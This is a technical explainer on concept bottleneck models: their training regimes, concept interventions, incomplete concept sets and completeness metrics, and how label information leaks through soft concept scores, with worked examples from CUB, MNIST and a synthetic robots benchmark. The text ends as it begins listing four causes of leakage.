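# How concept bottleneck models fail: missing concepts, information that bypasses the concepts, and dependence on the encoder

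## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what is it supposed to guarantee?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an input for a list of human-named properties, such as "black wings" for a photograph of a bird or "bone spurs" for an x-ray of a knee. It then predicts a label, such as the species or the severity of arthritis, from those scores alone. In an ordinary neural network, the numbers computed between the pixels and the label have no agreed meaning. With a CBM, a radiologist can notice a high score for bone spurs where the image only has an artefact, change that score and get a new prediction.

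By 2009, researchers were using named attributes as a middle step for recognising faces and animals, but end-to-end neural networks soon became more accurate than those systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with modern deep networks and gave it its current name. The literature has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, of which 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

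### From a photograph to a species

The input is x, the true values of the k concepts are c, and the label is y. The concept encoder g maps the input to k predicted scores, ĉ = g(x). The label predictor f maps those scores to a predicted label, so the whole model is ŷ = f(g(x)). Most of g is usually a pretrained network, called the backbone, which turns the pixels into a feature vector. A final layer turns that vector into concept scores. Koh and colleagues build a CBM from an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to k neurons and adding a training penalty when a neuron's output differs from the annotation for its concept.

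The standard test bed is the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, each labeled with 312 yes/no attributes. The labels are noisy because each came from a single crowdworker who was not a birder, and workers disagreed about, for example, whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so that if more than half of the crow photographs are labeled as having black wings, all of them get that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote. The resulting 112 concepts are the usual version of the dataset. Because of the vote, CUB concept labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. Every crow gets the same 112 values, even if its wing is out of frame, and the labels don't record differences between males and females or between young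 and adult birds. Koh and colleagues' other dataset, of 36,369 knee x-rays with ten graded concepts, has separate annotations for each image.

Given a photograph of a raven, the backbone produces a feature vector, and the last layer of g turns it into 112 scores, for example 0.95 for black plumage, 0.90 for a black beak and 0.20 for large size. On CUB, f is a single linear layer. For each of the 200 species, it multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results, and the model predicts the species with the highest total. Crows and ravens are both black with black beaks, so suppose that their totals differ only in the size term, with the raven's total exceeding the crow's by 2 × size − 1. At a size score of 0.20, the difference is −0.6, and the model predicts "crow". The mistake is easy to trace to the low size score, because plumage and beak contributed equally to both totals.

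### Three ways to train the two halves

Koh and colleagues compare three training regimes, which differ in what f is trained on and in whether the label loss can change the concept scores.

In independent training the two halves never meet until the model is in use. The encoder g learns to predict the concept annotations, and f learns to predict the label from the true concept values. In sequential training g learns first, in the same way, and f then learns from the scores that the finished g produces. This lets f adapt to the habits of g, for example by giving less weight to a concept that g often gets wrong. Joint training fits both at once by minimising a weighted sum over the training examples i and concepts j:

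Σᵢ [ L_label( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_concept( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

The first term penalises wrong labels and the second penalises wrong concepts. The developer chooses λ, which sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. As λ approaches zero, the concept annotations stop affecting training, and the model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network with one layer sized to the number of concepts. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knee task and λ = 0.01 for the bird task, choosing the value with the best label accuracy among those that kept concept accuracy high.

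| Regime | What g learns from | What f sees in training | What f sees in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept annotations | True concept values | Predicted scores |
| Sequential | Concept annotations | Scores from the finished g | Predicted scores |
| Joint | Concept annotations and label errors | Scores from g while g is still changing | Predicted scores |

When f, the model that predicts the label from the concepts, is trained independently, its inputs at test time differ from those it was trained on. In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), for instance, f is trained on true concept values but receives predicted probabilities at test time. Joint training avoids this mismatch, but it is the only regime in which the label loss directly affects the concept scores.

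### Soft, hard and vector-valued concepts

The form of a concept score determines how much information f can get from it. Soft scores are graded values, either probabilities between 0 and 1 or logits, the unbounded numbers that a sigmoid function converts to probabilities (a logit of 0 gives 0.5, and a logit of 3 gives about 0.95). Koh and colleagues feed logits to f in their sequential and joint bird models. Hard scores are either 0 or 1 and are usually produced by rounding the probability at a threshold of 0.5, as in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023). Rounding discards the encoder's uncertainty. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues regard that uncertainty as worth keeping, because uncertainty about a concept can itself be evidence about the label.

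Papers do not all use "hard" and "soft" in the same way. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" only for a model with binary scores and independent training, and "soft CBM" only for one with probabilities and joint training. It calls a jointly trained model with logits a "logit CBM". In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), "hard" and "soft" describe what f accepts at test time, regardless of how the model was trained.

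Some models represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), the network computes two vectors per concept for each input, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent". It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes the mixture p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻ to the label predictor. The user sees p, but the predictor receives the mixed vector, which has many coordinates and can hold much more information than whether the concept is present.

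### Correcting a concept, and reading the curve

In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept score with their own value. In the raven example, a birder sees that the size score of 0.20 is wrong and sets it to 1. The other 111 scores stay the same, g does not run again, and f recomputes its totals. The raven now leads by 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the model predicts "raven".

A logit has no natural value for "true", so Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data if the concept is present and to the 5th if it is absent. They also correct related bird concepts as a group, reasoning that a person who looks at a wing will name its colour rather than answer separate yes/no questions about red, black and brown. In a concept embedding model, raising p from 0.1 to 1 replaces the mixture with the pure "present" vector. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues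 make random corrections of this kind during training so that f learns to respond to them.

Experiments rarely involve an expert, so the true values come from the dataset's annotations. Researchers plot label accuracy against the number of concepts, or groups of concepts, corrected. The left end of this intervention curve is the model's ordinary accuracy. At the right end, every score has been overwritten. If each score is a single number, nothing from the image then reaches f, and accuracy shows how well f predicts from the true concepts. The curve rises when corrections improve accuracy and falls when they reduce it. If it stays flat, g may already have had those concepts right, or f may give them no weight.

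Koh and colleagues plot error instead of accuracy, so their curves fall when corrections help. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the root mean square error in the severity grade (on a scale from 0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model started with slightly higher error than the others and finished with lower error, as one would expect, because its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what the corrections supply.

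The shape of the curve between its two ends depends on the order in which concepts are corrected. Koh and colleagues corrected the knee concepts in an order fixed in advance, with the most useful first, and the bird concepts in random order, so many of the bird corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. Curves from two papers are hard to compare unless both correct concepts in the same order and the same groups. CUB curves need extra caution because the "true" values are species-wide majority votes, so each correction gives f information about the species as well as the photograph. Koh and colleagues limit this by setting the corrected value to 0 for any part that is not visible, but they still describe the bird results as optimistic.

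### Concepts without annotators

Annotating thousands of images for a hundred concepts is expensive, and most datasets have no such labels. From 2022 on, many CBMs have relied instead on a vision-language model (VLM) such as CLIP, which places images and texts in one vector space. An image vector x and the vector t of a phrase like "black wings" then have a cosine similarity,

cos(x, t) = x·t / (‖x‖ ‖t‖),

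which is high when the two point in nearly the same direction. That number, or something close to it, serves as the concept score. What remains is to find a list of phrases and fit a linear layer from scores to labels. If both halves of the VLM stay frozen, the weights and biases of that linear layer are, as *AdaCBM* (2024) notes, all there is to train.

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert an already trained network into a concept bottleneck model. They represent each concept as a direction in the network's feature space. They find this direction either by separating images with the concept from images without it, using 50 pairs of examples, or by passing the concept's name through CLIP's text encoder. When they use CLIP, they take the concept names from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "a cat has whiskers". An image's score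 for a concept is the projection of its features onto that concept's direction, and a sparse linear layer, in which most weights are zero, predicts the label from these scores.

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 to write the list of concepts. GPT-3 is asked for the most important features for recognising each class, things commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. Filters then delete phrases that are too long, too close to a class name, near-duplicates of each other, or hardly active in CLIP on the training images. A linear projection of the backbone's features computes the concept scores and is trained to imitate CLIP's, so the backbone can be any network. Concepts that the projection imitates poorly are dropped. The final layer keeps only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to read. For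 CUB, this method produces 211 concepts without human attribute labels.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo, which has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class, cuts them into shorter phrases, and selects phrases that are distinctive of the class and different from one another. LaBo scores each concept by the dot product of CLIP's image and text vectors, with no training beyond CLIP's own. Its linear layer is not sparse, but a softmax normalises the weights, and each class starts training with higher weights on the phrases taken from GPT-3's sentences about that class.

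*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls all such methods top-down because the concept list exists before training. Bottom-up methods instead extract patterns from images and name them afterwards. Knab and colleagues distinguish concept semantics, which is the choice of concepts and their intended meanings, from concept grounding, which is how a model detects those concepts in data. For the original bird models, people chose and defined the concepts, and their annotations guided the grounding. In the VLM recipe, a language model often chooses and defines the concepts and a VLM grounds them, and perhaps nobody has checked either step against a photograph.

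### Entropy and mutual information

Much of the debate about CBMs concerns how much information the concepts carry about the label, which can be measured using two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. If a bird is equally likely to be a crow, a raven, a robin or an eagle, two well-chosen yes/no questions identify it, and H(Y) = 2 bits. In general, H = −Σ p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, so entropy is lower when the probabilities are unequal. For example, if a bird has a 90% chance of being one species and a 10% chance of being another, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

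Mutual information, written I, is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the bird is black, it must be a crow or a raven; if not, it must be a robin or an eagle. Either way, the uncertainty about the species falls from 2 bits to 1, so the concept "black" carries 1 bit of information about the species. In symbols, I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), where H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the species Y that remains once the concept C is known. Adding the concept "large", which is true of the raven and the eagle, removes the remaining bit.

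The conditional mutual information I(Y; X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X, C) measures how much the image adds to what the concepts already reveal about the label. If the photograph is clear enough to identify the species, this quantity is 1 bit when "black" is the only concept and 0 when "large" is added. A concept set is complete if it brings this quantity to zero. CUB's concepts are close to complete by construction, because each species has one fixed row of 112 values, and those rows identify the species as long as no two are the same.

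### Three promises

The case for CBMs rests on three promises, each of which can fail.

The label is supposed to depend on the input only through the concepts. In the basic design, the architecture guarantees that the prediction depends on the input only through ĉ, the numbers that g produces, because f has no other input. But a user who reads "black wings: 0.95" assumes the prediction is based on black wings. For that to be right without a loss of accuracy, the true concepts must contain everything in the image that is relevant to the label. Knab and colleagues write this condition as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that the label is independent of the input given the concepts, or equivalently I(Y; X|C) = 0. It is an assumption about the data and the concept list, so no choice of architecture can make it true.

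Each score is also supposed to measure the concept it is named after. The usual check is concept accuracy, the agreement between predicted and annotated concepts on held-out images. Koh and colleagues caution that a model that has learned a spurious cue for a concept will still score well if the held-out images share the quirks of the training set. In the VLM recipe, there may be no annotations to compare the predictions with.

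Finally, correcting a model's concepts is supposed to make its label predictions more accurate. Intervenability is the degree to which label accuracy rises as more concepts are corrected. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats it as the working test of whether a model uses its concepts, and adds that an intervention doesn't have to correct a mistake. For example, a radiologist who already knows of a bone spur can enter it as a hint before the model processes the x-ray. A concept also doesn't have to cause the disease for an intervention to help. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, and correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the predicted grade even though reducing the patient's swelling would not change the arthritis.

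## What happens when the concept set leaves out something the task needs?

A concept set is incomplete when it leaves out something relevant to the label. Researchers define completeness in two ways, and a set can meet one definition without meeting the other.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls a set complete when I(Y; X|C), the information that the image adds to the concepts, is close to 0. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call a set incomplete whenever H(Y|C) is above 0, so that the concepts leave some doubt about the label. The two quantities differ by one term:

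H(Y|C) = I(Y; X|C) + H(Y|X, C)

The last term, H(Y|X, C), is the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who has both the image and the concepts. Suppose a knee's severity grade depends partly on the judgement of the radiologist who gave it, so nobody could be sure of the grade from the x-ray. Then H(Y|X, C) is above 0, and so is H(Y|C), however long the concept list is. I(Y; X|C) can still be 0, because the concepts may already capture everything the image shows about the grade. But if H(Y|C) is 0, I(Y; X|C) must be 0 too, because the concepts already determine the label.

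I(Y; X|C) is the better guide to whether a CBM can match an opaque network, since that network predicts from the image alone, but H(Y|C) better indicates how often a CBM can be right.

### The cap on accuracy

Suppose an image shows three fair coins that were tossed independently. Each coin is a concept (c₁, c₂ and c₃) with the value 0 or 1, and the label is the value that comes up at least twice. The annotators recorded only c₁ and c₂.

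Half the time, c₁ and c₂ agree, and they determine the majority whatever c₃ is. The other half, they disagree, and the label equals c₃, which is equally likely to take either value. The remaining uncertainty is 0 bits in half of the cases and 1 bit in the other half, so H(Y|C) = 0.5 bits. The best possible accuracy is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. An opaque network could reach 100%, because the image shows c₃. If the third coin were out of the frame, I(Y; X|C) would be 0, and the opaque network could not exceed 75% either.

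Correcting c₁ or c₂ cannot raise accuracy above 75%. If the concept encoder gets c₁ wrong, a person can fix the value, and accuracy can return to 75%. But when c₁ and c₂ are both right and disagree, a person has no concept error to correct.

For any concept set, the best label predictor picks the most probable label for each combination of concept values. Its accuracy is the average of max P(y|c) over those combinations, and no predictor using only the true concept values can be more accurate, however it is trained. A CBM that does better must be giving its label predictor extra information, such as through leakage in the concept scores or a side channel around them.

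Reducing uncertainty about the label doesn't always raise accuracy. If the annotators had recorded only c₁, the best guess would be that the majority equals c₁, which is right 75% of the time. Adding c₂ cuts the uncertainty from 0.81 bits to 0.5 bits, but the best possible accuracy stays at 75%. An informative concept can therefore show no benefit in an accuracy test until someone adds the concept that complements it.

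### A missing concept in the robots benchmark

On real datasets, nobody knows exactly which concepts the label depends on, so it is hard to tell a missing concept from a poorly trained model. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid this problem by using images of fictional robots and writing the rule that labels each one a "Glorp" or a "Drent". The robots vary in nine body parts, including ten kinds of feet and six kinds of hands, which gives 7,680 different robots. The models receive them as 32 × 32 pixel images.

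A robot gets 6 points each for a closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears, and 8 for pointy feet. It loses 3 points for knees and 2 for elbows. A robot with more than 16.5 points is nearly always a Glorp, and one with fewer is nearly always a Drent. Most exceptions are among the 8% of robots that are half a point from this threshold, 11% of which have the opposite label. A model given information about every body part would be right 99% of the time.

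The missing-concept experiment simulates annotators who choose concepts from a limited sample. Five of the ten foot subtypes are pointy and five are flat, but the training images contain only three of each kind. Annotators might list those six shapes without realising that only pointiness matters. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore compare two concept sets. The full set has seven concepts, including whether the feet are pointy or flat. The "discovered" set replaces that concept with six, one for each foot subtype in the training images, for a total of twelve. All ten subtypes are equally common in the test images, so 40% of the test robots have feet that match none of the six foot concepts.

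An opaque network trained on the same images reaches 88%. With the full set, the CBM starts at 84.5% and rises to 92.0% after corrections. With the discovered set, it starts at 77.6% and rises to only 85.7%, still about 2 points below the opaque network. The full set has fewer concepts than the discovered set, so a longer list is not necessarily more complete.

Because we know the rule, we can calculate the accuracy cap for each group of robots. The feet matter only for the 62.5% of robots that have two or three of the five features worth 6 points. Robots with fewer are Drents and robots with more are Glorps, whatever their feet look like. When the feet matter but are unknown, the best guess is right about 64% of the time, so the overall cap for robots with unfamiliar feet is 77%. When the concepts do reveal whether the feet are pointy, the cap rises to 93%. It falls short of 99% because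 neither concept set includes elbows. For example, a robot with pointy feet, knees and two of the five features has 17 points and is probably a Glorp, but elbows would lower its score to 15 and make it a Drent.

| Concept set | Feet of the test robots | Cap implied by the rule | CBM after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (7 concepts) | Seen in training | 93% | 93% |
| Full (7 concepts) | Not seen in training | 93% | 91% |
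| Discovered (12 concepts) | Seen in training | 93% | 92% |
| Discovered (12 concepts) | Not seen in training | 77% | 77% |

The CBM is within 2 points of the cap in every row, so better training could improve it very little. Not quite all the concepts were corrected, because Skirzyński and colleagues corrected a robot's concepts only if they estimated more than a 20% chance that a correction would change its label. However, the comparison with the opaque network favours the CBM, because corrections supply true values that the opaque network never receives. Knees, for example, are so hard to make out at this resolution that the concept encoder does no better than chance on them without correction.

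Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three architectures that give the label predictor more information about the image than the listed concepts provide. With the discovered set, none beat the opaque network after corrections. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector, came closest, at about 88%. They then trained simple classifiers to tell pointy feet from flat ones using only that model's vectors. A classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet was 99% accurate on other such robots. One trained on familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run. The vectors contained the missing information, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could hardly use.

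Another of the three is an energy-based model that uses one encoding of the image both to detect concepts and to predict the label. Training it on the incomplete concepts made that encoding worse. When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained the model without the concept terms in its loss, its accuracy before corrections rose by 8 points.

### Removing concepts from CUB

CUB appears in 72 of the 123 papers that Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed. Its usual 112 concepts are nearly complete, so researchers who want to study incompleteness on CUB have to delete some first.

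Espinosa Zarlenga trained several kinds of CBM on CUB with different numbers of concepts and found that missing concepts hurt independently trained models the most. One version used a random quarter of the 28 concept groups, or 22 concepts. With these concepts, an independently trained CBM identified 47.61% of the birds, while a model that also had a side channel of 500 extra neurons identified 73.31%. Both models predicted the concepts about equally well, so better concept detection can't explain the gap. Correcting only some of the side-channel model's concepts was also enough for it to outperform the independent CBM with all 22 corrected.

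Independent training loses the most accuracy because the label predictor learns from true concept values, which are all 0 or 1. If two species have the same 22 values, nothing in its training data separates them. In sequential and joint training, the label predictor learns from the encoder's graded scores instead. A score for "black wings" may tend to be 0.95 for one species and 0.85 for another, even though the true value is 1 for both, and the label predictor can use that difference to distinguish them. These models lose less accuracy as concepts are removed, but their scores then carry information beyond the named concepts.

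CUB's completeness also depends on the majority vote. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a CBM on the first 25 species, using all 312 attributes as originally annotated for each photograph. It identified 39.6% of the birds before corrections and 70.6% after every attribute was set to its annotated value. This was one training run on about 1,400 images, and some of the remaining errors probably come from crowdworkers' mistakes and the small sample. Still, a long list of attributes is much less informative when the annotations describe the photograph instead of the species.

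### Why real concept sets are incomplete

The most obvious reason concept sets are incomplete is the cost of annotation. Most of the datasets in use also predate CBMs, and their creators didn't choose the attributes to explain a particular label.

Even with unlimited money, someone would have to know which concepts to annotate. Nobody is certain which features of an x-ray best predict arthritis, and medical research may change the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that it is hard to anticipate which concepts future tasks will need. A hospital might annotate its scans to grade arthritis and later want to predict which patients will need surgery.

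Language models make it easy to list concepts, but the list can still have gaps. GPT-3 can describe a typical raven, but without the training images it can't determine which details distinguish the ravens and crows in a particular dataset. Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that automatic methods work only for concepts that people can put into words and that a pretrained model can detect. The concepts needed for specialised medical images may meet neither condition.

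Espinosa Zarlenga's main evidence is that CBMs with automatically generated concepts tend to be less accurate than opaque networks in tests by the CBMs' own developers. This is taken to mean that the concept lists lack information present in the images. That inference is plausible, but the gap could also come from poor concept detection, which had a large effect on the robots benchmark. Before any corrections, the CBM with the discovered set of twelve concepts was 77.6% accurate when it learned from true concept labels. Accuracy fell by nearly 6 points, to 71.9%, when CLIP scored the same concepts. Replacing them with twelve concepts written by the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored by CLIP, made little difference, with accuracy at 72.7%.

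### Judging a concept set before training a CBM

Knowing whether a concept set is adequate before building a CBM on it would save a lot of work. At least three scores are meant to measure this, but they measure quite different things.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, start from an opaque network that someone has already trained. They fit a function that turns concept scores back into the network's internal features, run the rest of the network on the result, and record the accuracy. The completeness score is

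(A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_network − A_chance)

where A_concepts is the best accuracy they can get from the concept scores, A_network is the accuracy of the original network, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. In the coin example, c₁ and c₂ score (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5. A score of 1 means that the concepts do as well as the network, even if both are often wrong, so the score is closer in spirit to I(Y; X|C) than to H(Y|C).

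This score measures how much of the task the concepts can support, which is what we want to know. But like accuracy, it doesn't always reflect what a concept contributes. c₁ alone also scores 0.5, so adding c₂ doesn't raise the score. And because the concept scores are graded values computed from the network's features, they may carry more information than the named concepts do, which would make the set look more complete than it is.

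The "goodness of concepts" metric of Tapli and colleagues needs only a VLM and the images. They compute the cosine similarity between each image and each concept phrase, subtract the mean over the training data and divide by the standard deviation. They keep the 100 highest values for each image, convert them to probabilities with a softmax, and calculate the entropy. The metric is the average entropy over all images. Low entropy means a few concepts stand out. A second version averages the similarities within each class before computing the entropy, so that it reflects which concepts are typical of a class.

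Tapli and colleagues compared relevant concepts with words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law and with random strings of letters. The relevant concepts were human-annotated attributes for CUB and phrases written by GPT-3 for ImageNet100 (a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes of object) and Places365 (365 types of scene). These are the results for single images, using a VLM called SAIL:

| Concept set | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
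|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 |
| Roman law terms | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 |

The entropies use natural logarithms, so the maximum for 100 concepts is ln 100, or about 4.605. Relevant concepts have the lowest entropy on all three datasets, but on CUB the margin is small. Spreading the probability evenly over 74 concepts would give an entropy of 4.305, and spreading it over 95 would give 4.553. For the relevant concepts on Places365, the equivalent number of concepts is 22.

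The ranking also depends on the VLM. With CLIP, the Roman law terms score 4.422 on CUB, better than the 4.456 of the human-annotated attributes. Across the four VLMs and three datasets, the Roman law terms score better than the relevant concepts in 4 of the 12 single-image comparisons, although Tapli and colleagues describe the separation between relevant and irrelevant concepts as consistent. They do caution that no single threshold works for all VLMs.

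They also tried using the metric to clean up a set of 75% CUB attributes and 25% random strings, by repeatedly deleting the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random strings made up 17.9% of the deletions, compared with 13.7% when they deleted concepts at random. The improvement is small, and 17.9% is still below the 25% share that random strings had in the original set.

More fundamentally, low entropy shows that a concept set is selective, not that it is complete. If a list includes "black plumage" and "black beak" but nothing about size, a few concepts will stand out for every crow and raven, so the entropy will be low even though the list can't separate the two species. Averaging within classes doesn't fix this, because crows and ravens can have concentrated but identical profiles. The metric can help to spot a list unrelated to the images, at least with some VLMs, but it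 can't detect that a relevant list is missing something.

Verghese and colleagues use a pre-model incompleteness score, which estimates how much information about the label a concept set leaves unexplained. They applied it to 80 sets of 50 concepts from CUB and trained three models on each set, all with a side channel. Models trained on sets with higher scores had somewhat lower label accuracy, and correcting their concepts made predictions worse more often.

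This score targets completeness more directly than the entropy metric does, and Verghese and colleagues checked it against the behaviour of trained models. The link with accuracy was fairly weak (coefficient −0.186, 95% confidence interval −0.347 to −0.025), possibly because a side channel can supply some of what the concepts lack. Models restricted to their concepts would be a stricter test. All 80 sets come from one dataset, so it isn't clear how well the score would work on others.

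### Searching for missing concepts

A developer can tell from a low completeness score that something is missing, but not what it is. Some methods try to find the missing concepts in the model's own features. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) adds trainable vectors to an existing concept set to capture what the named concepts miss. It then replaces these vectors, whose meaning is unclear, with named concepts from a large bank of candidates. The method can't name a missing concept that isn't in the bank.

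Other methods don't start from a list of concepts. As Tapli and colleagues describe it, *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds CLIP's image vectors from a small number of active components. It treats each component as a concept and names it after the phrase with the most similar CLIP vector. This can find visual patterns that nobody thought to list. But Tapli and colleagues argue that methods that start from images miss concepts that aren't directly visible, such as context and abstract relations. Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that the resulting models still perform worse than opaque networks.

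Another difficulty with the robots is that four of the ten foot subtypes never appear in the training images, so no search of those images could find them. A search would have to find the more general concept of pointiness by identifying what three of the six subtypes in the training images have in common. The concept embedding model's vectors contained information about pointiness, but Skirzyński and colleagues found it by training a classifier to detect pointy feet, which they could do only because they already knew that pointiness mattered.

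## How does label information leak through the concept scores?

In the three-coin example, the annotators recorded only c₁ and c₂, whose true values predict the majority at most 75% of the time. A CBM with soft scores can still get every label right, because a score between 0 and 1 can encode more than whether a concept is present.

Suppose the concept encoder scores c₂ as 0 or 1 but uses four values for c₁. When c₁ is 1, its score is 0.9 or 0.6, and when c₁ is 0, its score is 0.4 or 0.1. The encoder gives the higher score in each pair when the unrecorded coin, c₃, is 1. The label predictor computes score₁ + 0.5 × score₂ and predicts 1 if the total exceeds 0.75.

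| c₁ | c₃ | score₁ | Total and prediction if c₂ = 0 | Total and prediction if c₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9, predicts 1 | 1.4, predicts 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6, predicts 0 | 1.1, predicts 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4, predicts 0 | 0.9, predicts 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1, predicts 0 | 0.6, predicts 0 |

All eight predictions are correct. This is an example of leakage, where the scores carry information about the label or other concepts beyond what the true concept values carry. Concept accuracy doesn't reveal the leakage, because score₁ rounds to the right value every time. A user who sees 0.6 would probably think the model is unsure about the first coin, even if that coin is in plain view.

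The problem appears when a person intervenes by replacing a concept score with the concept's true value. If the coins are 1, 0 and 0, score₁ is 0.6 and the model correctly predicts 0. Replacing 0.6 with 1, the true value of c₁, makes the model wrongly predict 1. If someone enters the true value of c₁ for every image, the prediction always equals c₁, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

The gap within each pair can also be too small to notice. Scores of 0.999 and 0.990 when c₁ is present, and 0.010 and 0.001 when it is absent, work just as well with the rule score₁ + 0.989 × score₂ > 0.9945. In joint training, the concept loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value. The wide gap adds 0.31 to this loss on average, and the narrow gap adds less than 0.006. Either gap can lower the label loss by up to 0.35. Raising λ, the weight on the concept loss, can make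 leakage harder to see without removing it. The wide gap lowers the total loss only if λ is below about 1.1, but the narrow gap still lowers it at λ = 60, as long as the label predictor's weights are large enough to magnify the difference.

### Leakage when the encoder never sees the label

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that sequential training isn't enough to prevent leakage, even though the encoder learns only from concept annotations and so isn't trained on a label loss that could reward leakage.

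One experiment classified images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and every 4 and 5 was removed from the training and test images. Both concepts were therefore false for every image and could not help predict the label. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, accuracy should have been 50%. The encoder was trained first, without the odd/even labels, but a label predictor trained on its concept probabilities reached 69%.

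Lockhart and colleagues explain the leakage geometrically. In one of their datasets, each point belongs to one of four clusters at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two, and the labels from bottom to top are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the label. To detect the concept, the encoder learns a boundary between the two lower clusters and the two upper ones, and its score rises with height. If the score were the sigmoid of the height, the clusters would score about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. As in the coin example, "absent" and "present" would each have two possible scores, the lower for label 0 and the higher for label 1. This leakage occurs even when the encoder is trained without any label loss. Lockhart and colleagues predicted the label with 86% accuracy from the soft scores and 50% from the rounded ones.

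Something similar happens with the digits. The score for "is a 4" had a −0.72 correlation with the images' first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

The amount of leakage also depends on technical choices unrelated to the concepts, such as whether the encoder's outputs are bounded. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' datasets, the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Scores from sequential training reached 95.9% when the encoder's outputs were unbounded, and 89.5% when a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1. A learned score that predicts the label well is therefore weak evidence that the concept matters. For example, a model's tremor score might predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors were barely related to it in the data.

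CBMs that score concepts with a vision-language model usually train the label predictor afterwards, so Parisini and colleagues expect these CBMs to leak in the same way. An image's similarity to the phrase "black wings" probably depends on much more than the wings in the image.

### Missing concepts and spare neurons

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested joint training on a version of the majority task. They drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, and turned them into seven input features. Each concept was whether one of the numbers was positive, and the label was whether at least two of the numbers were positive. One model had only the concepts for x and y.

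They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance. A network given the true values of the two concepts had an AUC of 0.875 and an accuracy of 75%. That is the highest accuracy possible from two concepts, as with the coins, although Mahinpei and colleagues put the maximum at about 83%. The CBM trained jointly on the same two concepts had an AUC of 0.999. Each of its concept scores predicted the sign of z with an AUC of about 0.75, although z is independent of both named concepts.

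Adding a third neuron with no assigned concept, to carry the missing information, did not remove the leakage. The scores for x and y still predicted the sign of z, with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Mahinpei and colleagues add that the new neuron didn't reliably learn the missing concept, since its AUC for z was 0.4 ± 0.4 across runs. This is weaker evidence against the remedy than the remaining leakage, because nothing determines whether a high value of the unlabeled neuron should mean "positive" or "negative". A neuron with an AUC near 0 therefore carries as much information about the sign of z as one with an AUC near 1.

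Even with all three concepts annotated, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC above 0.6. Completing the concept set reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues trained models under different conditions to separate the causes of leakage. They measured leakage with two scores, one for extra information about the label and one for extra information about other concepts. They used three synthetic datasets, as well as CUB and HAM10K (a collection of skin-lesion images). They identified four causes.

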